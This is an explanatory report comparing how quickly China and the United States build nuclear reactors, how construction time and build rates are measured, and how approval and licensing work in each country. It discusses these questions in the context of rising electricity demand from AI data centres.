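# Reactor construction in China and the United States, and what governments can do to build faster for AI

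## How is a reactor built, and why has AI made the time it takes a government concern?

A nuclear power plant uses the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. Apart from its heat source, the plant is much like one that burns coal. The reactor is the hard part to build. Most reactors under construction today are pressurised water reactors, in which pumps push water through the hot fuel at a pressure high enough to keep the water liquid. That water heats a second circuit, where the steam forms. In May 2026, China had 36 reactors under construction, about half of the world's total, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026).

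Governments have long worried about slow reactor construction, mostly because an owner borrows billions and pays interest for years before selling any electricity. The United States has built only two large reactors from scratch in recent decades, both at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, and they were finished years late and billions of dollars over budget, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans for 10 new large nuclear reactors* (2026). Since 2025, American officials and executives have also worried that the country could lose its lead in AI if it builds reactors too slowly.

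### From a map to the grid

Before construction begins, the owner chooses a reactor design and a site with firm ground, cooling water and access to the grid. The owner is typically a utility in the United States and a state-owned company in China.

The project then needs permission. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can grant a construction permit, which lets the owner build the plant but not run it, or a combined licence, which covers both. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, decides whether a project goes ahead. The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) separately reviews the site and issues permits for construction, the first loading of fuel and operation, according to *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* by Christopher Nye of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank.

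Some components take so long to make that the owner has to order them years before installation. These long-lead items include the pressure vessel, which holds the fuel, and the turbine. An owner who orders early risks paying for parts of a plant that never gets built, but Westinghouse (2026), the American reactor company, expects advance purchases to bring new US plants forward by up to three years.

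Meanwhile, crews clear the land, dig the foundations and lay roads and drains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports*, dates the start of construction from the first major pour of concrete for the slab under the reactor building, so official statistics don't count this earlier work as construction. (PRIS is the agency's database of the world's power reactors.) Crews then spend years building walls and installing steel, pipes and cable, and at some point a crane lowers the pressure vessel into place.

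Once the cooling circuit is complete, engineers test it cold. At Vogtle, they filled it with water, raised the pressure above normal operating levels, then lowered it to the design pressure and checked the welds and pipe joints for leaks, NucNet reported in *Cold Hydrostatic Testing Complete At US AP1000 Plant* (2022). At Flamanville 3 in France, inspectors checked more than 500 welds at a pressure above 240 bar, according to Power Magazine. The China Nuclear Energy Association considers this test the transition from installation to commissioning, Kraev (2025) noted in *Cold Hydraulic Testing Completed At China's Xudapu-3 Nuclear Plant*.

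Hot testing comes next. The vessel still holds no fuel, so the coolant pumps supply the heat. Capitol Beat reported that operators at Vogtle's Unit 3 planned to run four of these pumps until the plant reached working temperature and pressure, and then bring the turbine up to speed. Georgia Power, the owner, allowed six to eight weeks for this. On a normal schedule, fuel follows soon afterwards. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) places WANO's final readiness review after the hot tests and one to two months before the first fuel goes in. Unit 3 began its hot tests in April 2021 but did not take on fuel until October 2022, 18 months later.

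Once the fuel is loaded, operators bring the reactor slowly to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction first sustains itself. A reactor can be critical while producing almost no power. Useful output begins when the owner connects the generator to the grid. The IAEA calls the next period "trial operation", and it ends when the contractors hand the plant over and the owner declares it in commercial operation. These last steps can go quickly. Ostrovets 1 in Belarus began start-up on 7 August 2020, was connected to the grid on 3 November and reached full power on 12 January 2021, according to World Nuclear News (*Ostrovets unit 1 enters commercial operation*).

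### Five years or twelve

Here is an invented plant on which nothing goes badly wrong.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Owner chooses site and design | January 2028 | 0 |
| Owner orders the long-lead items | January 2032 | 4 years |
| Government approves the project; site preparation begins | January 2033 | 5 years |
| First concrete | July 2034 | 6 years 6 months |
| Cold tests | July 2038 | 10 years 6 months |
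| Hot tests | November 2038 | 10 years 10 months |
| Fuel loading | March 2039 | 11 years 2 months |
| Criticality | May 2039 | 11 years 4 months |
| Grid connection | July 2039 | 11 years 6 months |
| Commercial operation | January 2040 | 12 years |

The same reactor can accurately be said to have taken five years or twelve, depending on when the count starts and ends. The company that built it can advertise five years, from first concrete to grid connection. A critic who counts from the choice of site to commercial operation gets twelve. A minister who counts from approval to criticality gets a little over six, and a data-centre company that signed up for the power on the day the owner ordered the pressure vessel waits seven and a half.

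From here on, construction time means the time from first concrete to first grid connection, as in the five-year figure, unless another end point is given. The main reason to use these dates is that the IAEA defines both the same way for every country. Forecasts are less consistent. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an independent annual survey, also counts grid connection as a reactor's start-up, but warns that owners often give expected dates for "completion" or "commercial operation" instead, and sometimes name only a year.

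The definition of construction time excludes everything before the first concrete is poured, so a government could halve the time it takes to license a reactor without changing the country's average construction time. The US Energy Department wants to help finance ten large reactors, and its goal, the Associated Press reported, is to have all ten under construction by 2030 and supplying power from the mid-2030s. That implies a construction time of roughly five years, but the total time from the announcement in June 2026 is closer to nine. The three years that Westinghouse hopes to save with early orders may also barely reduce construction time, if most of the saving comes from pouring the first concrete sooner.

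Comparisons between reactors and data centres can mislead in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI sites using satellite images and permits, measures build times from when land clearing becomes visible. Comparing its figures with reactor construction times therefore counts site preparation for the data centre but not for the reactor.

Construction time also differs from build rate, which is the number of reactors or gigawatts a country starts or connects in a year. A country that finishes each reactor in five years but builds only one at a time connects one every five years, while a country that takes ten years per reactor but has thirty in progress connects three a year. If the pace is steady, the number under construction is roughly the number started each year multiplied by the construction time in years. China's figures fit this relationship, since 36 reactors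 under construction at about six years each implies six starts a year, and the EIA counts six starts in 2025.

According to the EIA, China connected only 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of new nuclear capacity to the grid in 2025, or about one large reactor, because the plants coming on line now were started years ago. A claim about China's build rate should therefore say whether it counts construction starts or grid connections. A company waiting for a particular plant cares about construction time, whereas a government comparing its electricity supply with a rival's should care more about build rate.

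### The reactors, and what a gigawatt runs

This report refers often to three kinds of reactor. The AP1000 is Westinghouse's large pressurised water reactor, which produces about 1.1 GW. Its emergency cooling relies on natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps, and builders assemble much of it from prefabricated modules. Six are running, four in China and two at Vogtle, and Chinese companies now build a domestic version, the CAP1000. The Hualong One is a pressurised water reactor of about the same size, developed in China, where it is the most common new design. Small modular reactors (SMRs) produce up to about 300 megawatts (MW) each and are meant to be made mostly in factories. China's first, the Linglong One, produces 100 MW.

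The Energy Department estimates that ten AP1000s could supply almost 10 million households, according to The Canadian Press (2026), so one could supply nearly a million. A single very large AI site now needs about as much power as one reactor produces. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the largest site it tracks, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware in November 2026. Epoch by default adds 20% for cooling and other losses at an operator like Amazon, which would bring the site's peak demand to about 1,240 MW, or 1.24 gigawatts (GW). That is a little more than the output of one AP1000, or about that of a dozen Linglong Ones.

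By the same arithmetic, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would need about two and a half AP1000s at the size planned for 2028. These numbers are rough, because Epoch expects only about four in five of its hardware estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and because the estimates are for the power a site can draw, which may be more than it draws on an ordinary day.

### How reactors became an AI question

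By the spring of 2025, official US policy linked reactors to AI and foreign rivalry. On 23 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, published in the *Federal Register* as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). Trump wrote that AI computing at military sites and national laboratories needed power that no attack or grid failure could interrupt. He added that the country had not used advanced reactors at the "scale or speed necessary", while its adversaries were exporting and deploying them. His argument was mainly about defence, and he did not name China.

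A month later, Rick Perry, a former energy secretary, announced that Fermi America, a company he had co-founded, planned to build a huge data-centre campus in Texas with its own nuclear and gas plants. He said that China was building 22 reactors "to power the future of AI" and that America was building none, as E&E News reported in *Rick Perry-led company plans to build nation's largest AI, nuclear project*.

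China's reactor programme is much older than AI's demand for electricity, so AI is unlikely to have been the motive. By Nye's count, China has had more reactors under construction than any other country for 19 years running, and its long-term plan for nuclear power dates from 2007. Chinese planners wanted electricity in general, and some of the plants also heat cities. AI data centres may well use some of the output.

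In July 2025 the White House made the broader case in *America's AI Action Plan* that US energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, and that "America's path to AI dominance" depended on changing that. Nuclear fission was only a small part of the plan. The plan listed it with geothermal energy and fusion as new sources to embrace, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

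The technology companies did not much mind where the power came from either. OpenAI warned that autumn of an "electron gap" with China, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had told Congress earlier in the year that the country needed energy "in all forms" (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*).

The reactor industry narrowed the argument to reactors. When the Energy Department announced its loans in June 2026, Westinghouse's chief executive, Dan Sumner, said that to lead in AI and advanced manufacturing "we need more American baseload energy", meaning power that runs around the clock, and that the way to get it was to build nuclear plants "at fleet scale". Westinghouse designed all ten of the reactors in question, so Sumner was also promoting his company's product, though he may still be right.

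Nye makes the matching argument about China, writing that AI data centres will help push up the world's demand for energy and that China's reactor programme is "of a piece with its ambitions to dominate the technologies of the future". This is Nye's reading of Chinese strategy, and Nye cites no decision to build a reactor for AI.

China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 and aims to add another 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, Yew and Wen report. How much this gap matters for AI is disputed. In *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, a commentator in *The Daily Star* wrote that the panic over the gap "looks overblown".

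Reactors account for little of the planned growth. China aims to raise its nuclear capacity from 62 GW at the end of 2025 to about 110 GW in 2030, an increase of about 3% of the planned 1,500 GW. Reactors run for far more hours of the year than wind or solar farms, so their share of the extra electricity would be several times larger, but most of it would still come from other sources.

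## How fast does each country build?

China's recent large reactors have mostly taken five to seven years from first concrete to grid connection, and the last two in the United States took ten. The two countries differ far more in how many reactors they start. China has started building between four and nine a year since 2021, while American companies have not started a large one since 2013.

### China

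The most quoted figures are average construction times of six years in China and about nine worldwide. The EIA used them again in June 2026, but they cover 2012 to 2021 and come from the 2022 edition of the World Nuclear Industry Status Report. The world average includes China's reactors, so the gap between China and the rest of the world was wider than three years.

China's newer reactors seem to have taken slightly less time to build. Zhangzhou 2, a Hualong One in Fujian province, joined the grid in 2025 after 62 months of construction, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry. The association's *China* lists four more Hualong Ones that followed in 2026: San'ao 1, Taipingling 1 and 2, and Changjiang 3. Builders poured the first concrete for these four between December 2019 and March 2021, so each took between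 5 and 6.5 years. The average for all five reactors is about 5.5 years.

Five reactors are a small sample, and all five share a design that Chinese crews had built before. Damien Ma, an energy analyst at the research firm Gavekal, still puts China's construction time at about six years (Zaremba, 2026, *China Will Dominate Global Nuclear Energy Through 2035, Analyst Says*). Six years is probably the safer estimate for a reactor that China starts today.

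New designs have taken longer to build. Fangchenggang 3, one of the early Hualong Ones, took just over seven years, from December 2015 to January 2023, by the dates in the World Nuclear Association's *China (mainland)*. China's first AP1000s took about nine years. The small Linglong One was due to start up in the first half of 2026 but missed that date.

Chinese builders also finish later than they plan. The reactors they started between 2010 and 2020 took about 45% longer than planned on average, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure cited in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, a sceptical review by Couture and van de Wiel (2026). At that rate, a reactor that took six years to build was planned to take just over four. China builds fairly quickly but sets optimistic schedules, so a forecast based on a Chinese company's planned completion date would be more realistic with a year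 or two added.

### The United States

American companies once built reactors faster than China does now. Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin took a little over three years, from first concrete in 1967 to grid connection in 1970. By the 1980s, construction times had become longer and more varied. St Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and came on line in 1983, while Seabrook in New Hampshire, started only a year earlier, took until 1990. Couture and van de Wiel find the same slowdown across the West, where reactors now take about three times as long to build as in the 1960s.

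Only three new reactors have joined the American grid since the mid-1990s. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee joined in 2016, 43 years after construction began, but its owner had stopped work for more than two decades of that time. Vogtle 3 and Vogtle 4 took about ten years each, from March 2013 to spring 2023 and from November 2013 to March 2024.

The two Vogtle reactors shared a site, owner, contractors and crews, so they are closer to one observation than two. If the project had gone well or badly for some local reason, the American average would have moved too. Vogtle wasn't slow by recent Western standards. By Couture and van de Wiel's count, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland took 18 years and Flamanville 3 in France took 17.

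One comparison of energy sources puts the time to build a new nuclear plant at 125 to 213 months. That range reasonably describes recent Western projects, but it is wrong for nuclear power in general, since even the lower figure is twice as long as Zhangzhou 2 took.

### What the averages leave out

The latest edition of the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, published on 29 September 2026, has 596 pages and eighteen authors, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). Its editor, the Paris analyst Mycle Schneider, doubts that the industry has much of a future. In the subtitle of his lecture on the previous edition, *Stand und Perspektiven der Atomindustrie* (2025, in German), he asks whether nuclear power faces expansion or a "descent into irrelevance". The report's data are still useful, and most of its counts are within one or two reactors of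 the industry association's.

The 2026 edition covers 16 reactors that joined the grid in nine countries between 2023 and 2025. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) reports that these reactors took an average of 10.9 years to build, or 9.1 without one outlier. These averages imply that the outlier took about 38 years (16 × 10.9 − 15 × 9.1). It is probably Mochovce 3 in Slovakia, where work began in the 1980s and then stopped for a long time. A median would summarize these build times better than a mean, because a single abandoned and revived project can't move it much.

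Such revivals also distort the lists of reactors under construction. The world total in the World Nuclear Association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide* includes five reactors in Brazil, Japan and Ukraine on which work has stopped. Of the reactors that have been under construction for more than ten years, the association knows of only one on which work never paused, a prototype in India.

Cancelled reactors cause a worse problem, because they never get a construction time. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered, some of them half-built. In 2013, American companies poured first concrete for four large reactors, two at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned its two reactors in 2017. The average of ten years covers only the two Vogtle reactors, which were completed, so an investor in 2013 who expected "about ten years"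 for all four would have been too optimistic. China seems not to have abandoned any large reactor after pouring first concrete, so counting cancellations widens the gap between the two countries.

Growth in construction creates a subtler bias, making the average build time of newly finished reactors too low. Suppose a country builds half its reactors in five years and half in ten, for a true average of seven and a half. It starts two reactors in 2015 and ten in 2020. In 2025 it finishes one slow reactor from 2015 and five quick ones from 2020, and those six took an average of 5.8 years. The five slow reactors from 2020 won't be finished, or counted, until 2030.

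China's programme is growing, so averages for the reactors it finishes around 2030 will probably make its build times look a little shorter than they really are. The American record has the opposite bias. Utilities started no reactors for decades after the late 1970s, so any reactor that joined the grid in 1990 must have taken more than ten years. American build times from that period are very long partly because of real delays and partly because the quick reactors had already finished.

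### Starts and connections

| Year | Construction starts in China | Reactors completed in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | 4 to 6 each year | 2 or 3 each year |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 2026, to early November | at least 4 | 4 |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Global Energy Monitor's *China is building half of the world's new nuclear power*, which counts a reactor as complete when it enters commercial operation. For later years, the last column counts grid connections. The World Nuclear Association names the six reactors that China started in 2024.

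Sources differ on how many reactors China started in 2025. The EIA gives six, a figure from the IAEA's database. In early January 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted seven, using data from the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association, according to Chinascope. The correct number is almost certainly nine, which is the count given by the World Nuclear Association, the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) and, by Green's account, the Status Report. These three agree on China even though they differ on how many reactors Russia and South Korea started.

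The lower counts probably reflect late reporting to the IAEA. Its database listed 29 Chinese reactors under construction on 17 January 2026 (IAEA, *Under Construction*, 2026) and 36 by May. China started building two reactors and finished two during those months, so the total should have stayed about the same. About seven reactors must have entered the database well after construction began.

Nine starts in one year is high for China, whose average from 2021 to 2025 was about six.

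Sources also disagree, though by less, over how many reactors China connected in 2025. The World Nuclear Association counts one, and the World Nuclear Industry Status Report's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026) counts two. The Status Report's world total for the year is 4.4 GW, against the IEA's 3 GW, so the extra reactor is about 1.4 GW. That matches the CAP1400, an enlarged Chinese version of the AP1000. The extra reactor is probably the second CAP1400 at Shidaowan, which the association still listed as unfinished in early 2026.

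The United States connected one reactor to the grid in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2025, and it began building none in those years. Green notes that construction began on 52 reactors worldwide between January 2020 and the end of 2025, and that Chinese or Russian companies were responsible for all but one, which was in South Korea. American companies once built at a rate that China has yet to sustain. They added 80 GW in 14 years, according to a congressman's figure in ANS's *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years*.

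### 36, 37, 39 or 58?

Several totals for Chinese reactors under construction circulated in 2026, and most of them are compatible. China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, published its count in April, and Lin's *China Is on Track to Being World's Top Nuclear Energy Producer* (2026) reports it. A week later, the industry's own association published another in its annual "blue book". Zheng's *China's nuclear energy transition continues relentless pace, ranking first globally* (2026) reports the blue book's main figures, and GMT8 Press' *Our country's total installed nuclear power capacity has reached 125 million kilowatts* (2026) adds the number of reactors waiting to start. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* gives the World Nuclear Association's September figures. The most recent Chinese total is in *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction*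 (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Operating | Under construction | Approved but not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | NNSA, in Lin | 62 | 39 | 11 |
| April | Industry blue book, in Zheng and GMT8 Press | 60 | 36 | 16 |
| May | IAEA data, in EIA | 60 | 36 | not given |
| July | Status Report, in Green | not given | 37 | not given |
| September | World Nuclear Association, in IntelliNews | 64 | 37 | not given |
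| November | Global Times | 64 | 56 with the next column | 56 with the previous column |

Both April counts add up to 112 reactors. The regulator and the industry counted the same reactors but categorized them differently. The blue book counts a reactor as operating once it enters commercial operation, whereas the regulator seems to include grid-connected reactors still in their trial period. The regulator also lists as under construction five reactors that the blue book lists as approved, probably because it counts construction from the day it issues the permit, which can be before the first concrete is poured.

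In July the State Council approved eight more reactors, bringing the total to 120. If 62 of those were operating, 58 were not, which is very likely the source of the industry's figure of 58. That figure includes approved reactors that are not yet under construction. By November two more were operating, leaving 56.

For comparing China with other countries, the sensible mid-2026 figure is 36 or 37 reactors, which includes only those where concrete has been poured. The World Nuclear Association now lists 39 under construction. Crews poured the first concrete at one of the newest, Haiyang 5, on 31 October.

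### Will China reach 110 GW by 2030?

China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 sets the goal of about 110 GW, according to Yicai's *1.1亿千瓦！中国核电2030目标明确* (2026). A separate plan for the power sector includes the same goal, according to Xinhua's *China targets 50-pct non-fossil power generation by 2030* (2026).

Adding the 64 GW that China had in September 2026 to the 42 GW it was building gives 106 GW, just short of the target, but this sum mixes net and gross capacity. Gross capacity is everything the generator produces, and net capacity is what remains after the plant has run its own pumps and other equipment. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) uses net figures for existing reactors and gross figures for future ones. Chinese officials use gross figures for both. Global Times gives the same 64 operating reactors a capacity of 68.6 GW, which brings the total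 to 110.6 GW.

So China would hit the target almost exactly if every reactor under construction in September were running by the end of 2030, but some won't be. The association's list in *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide* gives the expected year of grid connection for each of the 38 Chinese reactors under construction in early 2026. Three are due in 2031. The other 35 total about 40.5 GW, counting San'ao 3 once although it is listed twice. China ended 2025 with 62.5 GW, which makes 103 GW for 2030. The official figure for November 2026 is about a gigawatt ahead of this tally, so 104 GW may be a better estimate.

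That is five or six large reactors short of the target. Newer projects are unlikely to fill the gap. If Haiyang 5 were built at the same pace as Zhangzhou 2, it would join the grid in the last days of 2031. It would have to be finished in 50 months to count towards the target.

The 104 GW total depends on every reactor being finished on schedule. Lin reported in April that the regulator expected 70 reactors to be producing electricity by the end of 2026, but at the start of November there were 64. If every unfinished reactor is delayed by a year, those due in 2030 won't count towards the total, which falls to about 95 GW. A delay of that length is quite plausible, given the average overrun on earlier projects.

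*China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a similar view. The target requires China to add about 48 GW, or some 40 large reactors, in five years, and it "remains to be seen" whether it can. If China reaches between 95 and 104 GW, it is also unclear whether it will overtake the United States by 2030, because American reactors had a gross capacity of 102.5 GW in 2025, and restarts and uprates could add to that.

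### Earlier targets

CSIS notes that China has missed its nuclear target in each of the last three five-year plans. It aimed for 40 GW by 2015 and had less than 30 GW. It aimed for 58 GW by 2020 and began 2021 with 50 GW. The target for 2025 was 70 GW, and Global Energy Monitor forecast in 2024 that China would reach 63 GW. It reached 62.5 GW, so it added about five-eighths of the capacity it had planned to add from 2021 to 2025.

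When the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news reposted Zaremba's article on China's coming dominance, its editor noted at the top that China keeps beating its renewable targets and missing its nuclear ones. Green, another critic, points out that reactors outside China produced 14% less electricity in 2025 than in 2006, so China's programme is keeping the world total from falling.

China has missed its nuclear capacity targets, as critics say, but by a smaller margin each time: more than a quarter in 2015, 14% in 2020 and 11% in 2025. The delays have also become shorter. China passed its 2020 target of 58 GW around the middle of 2024, three and a half years late. It had 68.6 GW in November 2026 and will probably pass its 2025 target of 70 GW a little over a year late. If it has 104 GW in 2030, it will miss that year's target by about 5%.

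China fell 7.5 GW short of its plan over five years, but it still built faster than the United States. It added 12.5 GW in that time, while the United States added 2.2 GW at Vogtle.

China will have to build faster to meet its next goal. Yang Changli, who chairs the Chinese industry association, expects 200 GW by 2040, according to China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026). Starting from 104 GW at the end of 2030, China would have to connect nearly 10 GW, or about eight large reactors, each year for a decade. It started that many in only one of the five years to 2025.

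## How does a reactor get approved in each country, and what has the United States changed?

China can start only as many reactors as the State Council approves. The council has approved about ten a year since 2022, slightly more than the eight a year that China would need to connect in the 2030s to reach 200 GW. The United States sets no such limit. A company applies to the NRC, which decides whether the plant would be safe. The company then decides whether to build it, and often chooses not to.

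### A Chinese project, from plan to fuel

A Chinese reactor starts with a place in the national plan. The state planning agency and the energy administration under it pick sites that fit the country's capacity targets, and they give a state-owned company permission to start preliminary work. The company surveys and levels the ground and asks China's nuclear safety regulator, the NNSA, to review the site. The company may do this for years with no guarantee that a reactor will be built.

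In China, the State Council makes the main decision. On 31 July 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting that approved eight reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). Six are Hualong Ones, two each at Jinqimen, Taipingling and Zhuanghe. The other two are CAP1400s at Laiyang. China National Nuclear Corporation, whose subsidiaries own Jinqimen and Zhuanghe, said crews were already preparing both sites.

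The State Council had already approved two reactors each at Jinqimen and Taipingling on 29 December 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of four new reactors*. Both sites have room for six reactors, which the State Council approves two at a time. By the second pair, the owner already has roads, crews and a site that the NNSA has reviewed.

Even after the State Council approves a reactor, the owner can't pour concrete for the reactor building until the NNSA issues a construction licence. At Jinqimen, site work began in February 2024, less than two months after approval. Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction approval for first units at Jinqimen* reports that the NNSA later sent inspectors to check that everything was ready for the first concrete. The NNSA also reviewed the owner's application and concluded that the design principles met Chinese safety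 rules.

In China, the wait between State Council approval and first concrete varies a lot. The State Council approved ten reactors in April 2025, including two at Haiyang and two at Fangchenggang. Haiyang 5 waited 18 months. Fangchenggang's owner said it would start construction once it had the NNSA's permit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *China approves 10 new reactors*. Among reactors approved in earlier batches, Ningde 5 waited about a year, while Lufeng 1 waited only six months because its owner had long been preparing the site.

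The regulator's totals suggest that Haiyang is closer to the current norm. In April 2026, a year after the State Council approved those ten reactors, 11 approved reactors still had no construction permit, so most of the ten had probably waited at least a year. An earlier count in Yicai Global's *China Has Effective Nuclear Safety System, Ministry Says* was 13. If the eight reactors approved in July 2026 also wait about 18 months, the first will start construction in early 2028 and join the grid in 2033 or 2034.

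Before the owner loads fuel, the NNSA reviews the finished plant and its final safety analysis. Most of that review can happen during construction, so it needn't add time.

### When Beijing stops approving

The State Council can also stop the whole programme. On 16 March 2011, five days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, it suspended new approvals and ordered inspections of every Chinese reactor, including those still being built. Approvals resumed 19 months later, in October 2012, under stricter safety standards.

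The council also restricted new plants to the coast. Companies had already begun preparing inland sites at Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi, but none of the three has a reactor today. Critics of the inland plants worried about droughts and about contamination of rivers that supply millions of people. All eight reactors approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces.

China paused approvals of large commercial reactors again from 2016 to 2018, this time without an accident. The State Council had approved eight reactors in 2015. The pause came when growth in electricity demand had slowed and China's first AP1000s were running late. Chinese reactors take five to seven years to build, so the pause would lead to few new grid connections from about 2021 to 2025. It probably explains much of China's shortfall against its 2025 target.

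### How independent is the NNSA?

The NNSA is part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, which keeps it separate from the reactor companies and the energy planners, but all of them answer to the State Council. Under the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, the regulator helps draw up the national safety plan and the State Council approves it. An NNSA official who refused a licence to one of the eight new reactors would be blocking a project that the premier had just approved.

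The NNSA seems never to have publicly refused a construction licence to a large reactor that the State Council had approved. This could be because state companies submit good applications, problems get settled in private, or the regulator has no real veto. Chinese authorities publish too little to tell which. The NRC rarely refuses applications either, although in 2022 it turned down the first one from Oklo, an American start-up, because Oklo had not supplied enough information.

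Staffing at China's regulator, the NNSA, is a more concrete worry. In 2010, a visiting IAEA team judged the Chinese system effective but advised the government to give the regulator more resources. After Fukushima, China expanded the NNSA to about 1,000 people by the mid-2010s, counting its regional offices and technical support centre. But its workload has also grown, because China has added dozens of reactors since 2010. The NRC has had nearly 3,000 people in recent years to oversee fewer than 100 reactors, with almost none under construction.

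### Three American rulebooks

An American company can choose between three sets of rules, known by their part numbers in the federal code. Part 50, from 1956, has two steps. The company applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design, then applies for an operating licence while building the plant. Nearly every American reactor running today was licensed under Part 50.

Under the older two-step process, Part 50, an owner can spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Seabrook in New Hampshire was ready in 1986, but its owners waited until 1990 for a full-power licence, mainly because of a dispute over evacuation plans. The NRC introduced Part 52 in 1989 to address this problem. The company applies once, for a combined licence, and can run the plant if inspections confirm that it matches the licence. But the company must settle nearly the whole design before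 it starts building and go back to the NRC for many later changes. Vogtle 3 and 4 used Part 52.

Both rulebooks suit reactors cooled by ordinary water. A company with a sodium-cooled reactor had to ask for exemptions from rules that made no sense for its design. On 25 March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced Part 53, which sets safety standards for any type of reactor. A company can use a risk analysis to show how its design meets them, and can complete licensing in stages. Congress had asked for such a rule in 2019, and the NRC met its deadline almost two years early. Part 53 will probably make little difference to the AP1000, which already has a certified design under Part 52.

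Whichever route the company takes, NRC staff write a safety evaluation and an environmental review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established, has traditionally reviewed each application. The commissioners then hold a mandatory hearing on the staff's work, even if nobody objects to the plant. Opponents can ask for a separate, contested hearing before a panel of judges.

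State governments also regulate new plants. In many states a utility needs a commission's permission to charge customers for a new plant, and that decision can matter more to the owner than anything the NRC does. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, sets its own rates and doesn't need this permission. State approval doesn't have to add time, because it can come before the NRC's. Georgia's commission certified the new Vogtle reactors in 2009, three years before the NRC licensed them. Wyoming's siting council approved TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer in January 2025, while the NRC was still reviewing it.

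### How long reviews used to take

Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 in March 2008 and received it in February 2012, after 46 months. Licensing V.C. Summer took about four years. Florida Power & Light applied for two reactors at Turkey Point in 2009 and waited until 2018 for approval. The Turkey Point reactors were the last commercial-scale reactors the NRC approved before 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026).

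The NRC was responsible for only part of this time. Westinghouse was still revising the AP1000 design while the NRC reviewed Vogtle, and Florida Power & Light was in no hurry to build its proposed reactors at Turkey Point and never built them.

The NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Four started construction, and two now run. The licensing process is hard to blame for the ten that never started, since their owners already had licences. Supporters of reform could argue that the licences came too late, after natural gas had become cheap and electricity demand had stopped growing. Most of the applications date from 2007 to 2009, when utilities were keener to build. Faster reviews might therefore have led utilities to complete a few more reactors, or to start a few more and then abandon them.

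### The ADVANCE Act and the president's order

Congress passed the first big reform, the ADVANCE Act, with support from both parties. The act, signed on 9 July 2024, cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews, made it easier for the agency to pay bonuses, and required it to rewrite its mission statement. Since January 2025 the mission has included enabling nuclear power as well as keeping it safe.

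A lesser-known part of the Act may matter more for large reactors. If a company applies to build an already licensed design, such as the AP1000, at or next to an existing nuclear site, the NRC should finish its technical review within 18 months of accepting the application and decide within 25 months.

President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which blamed the NRC for much of the collapse in American reactor construction. The order noted that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 and that only two reactors have since gone from approval to commercial operation, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, four times today's capacity.

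The order also set an 18-month limit for deciding on any new reactor. The NRC adopted the number at once but applies it to a shorter part of the process. Trump's limit runs from "the first required step in the regulatory process" to the final decision on an application to build and operate a reactor. The NRC counts from the day it accepts an application as complete to the day its staff issue the final safety evaluation. That excludes the acceptance check, which typically takes a month or two, and the hearing and commissioners' vote that follow the evaluation. The NRC's schedules also aren't binding, though it plans to set fixed deadlines in a future rule.

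The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a financial reason to keep to its schedules. It charges applicants by the hour, and Trump's order suggests that this rewarded slow reviews. For the 2026 fiscal year, the agency introduced caps on the total fee for a review, so it collects nothing more from the applicant once the fee reaches the cap.

### The rules are late

The rewrite is much larger than the agency's usual rulemaking. Sabrina Atack, a senior NRC official, told reporters in May 2026 that the agency usually completes three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. At that time it had 33 in progress and had finished five of the 27 it planned under the order.

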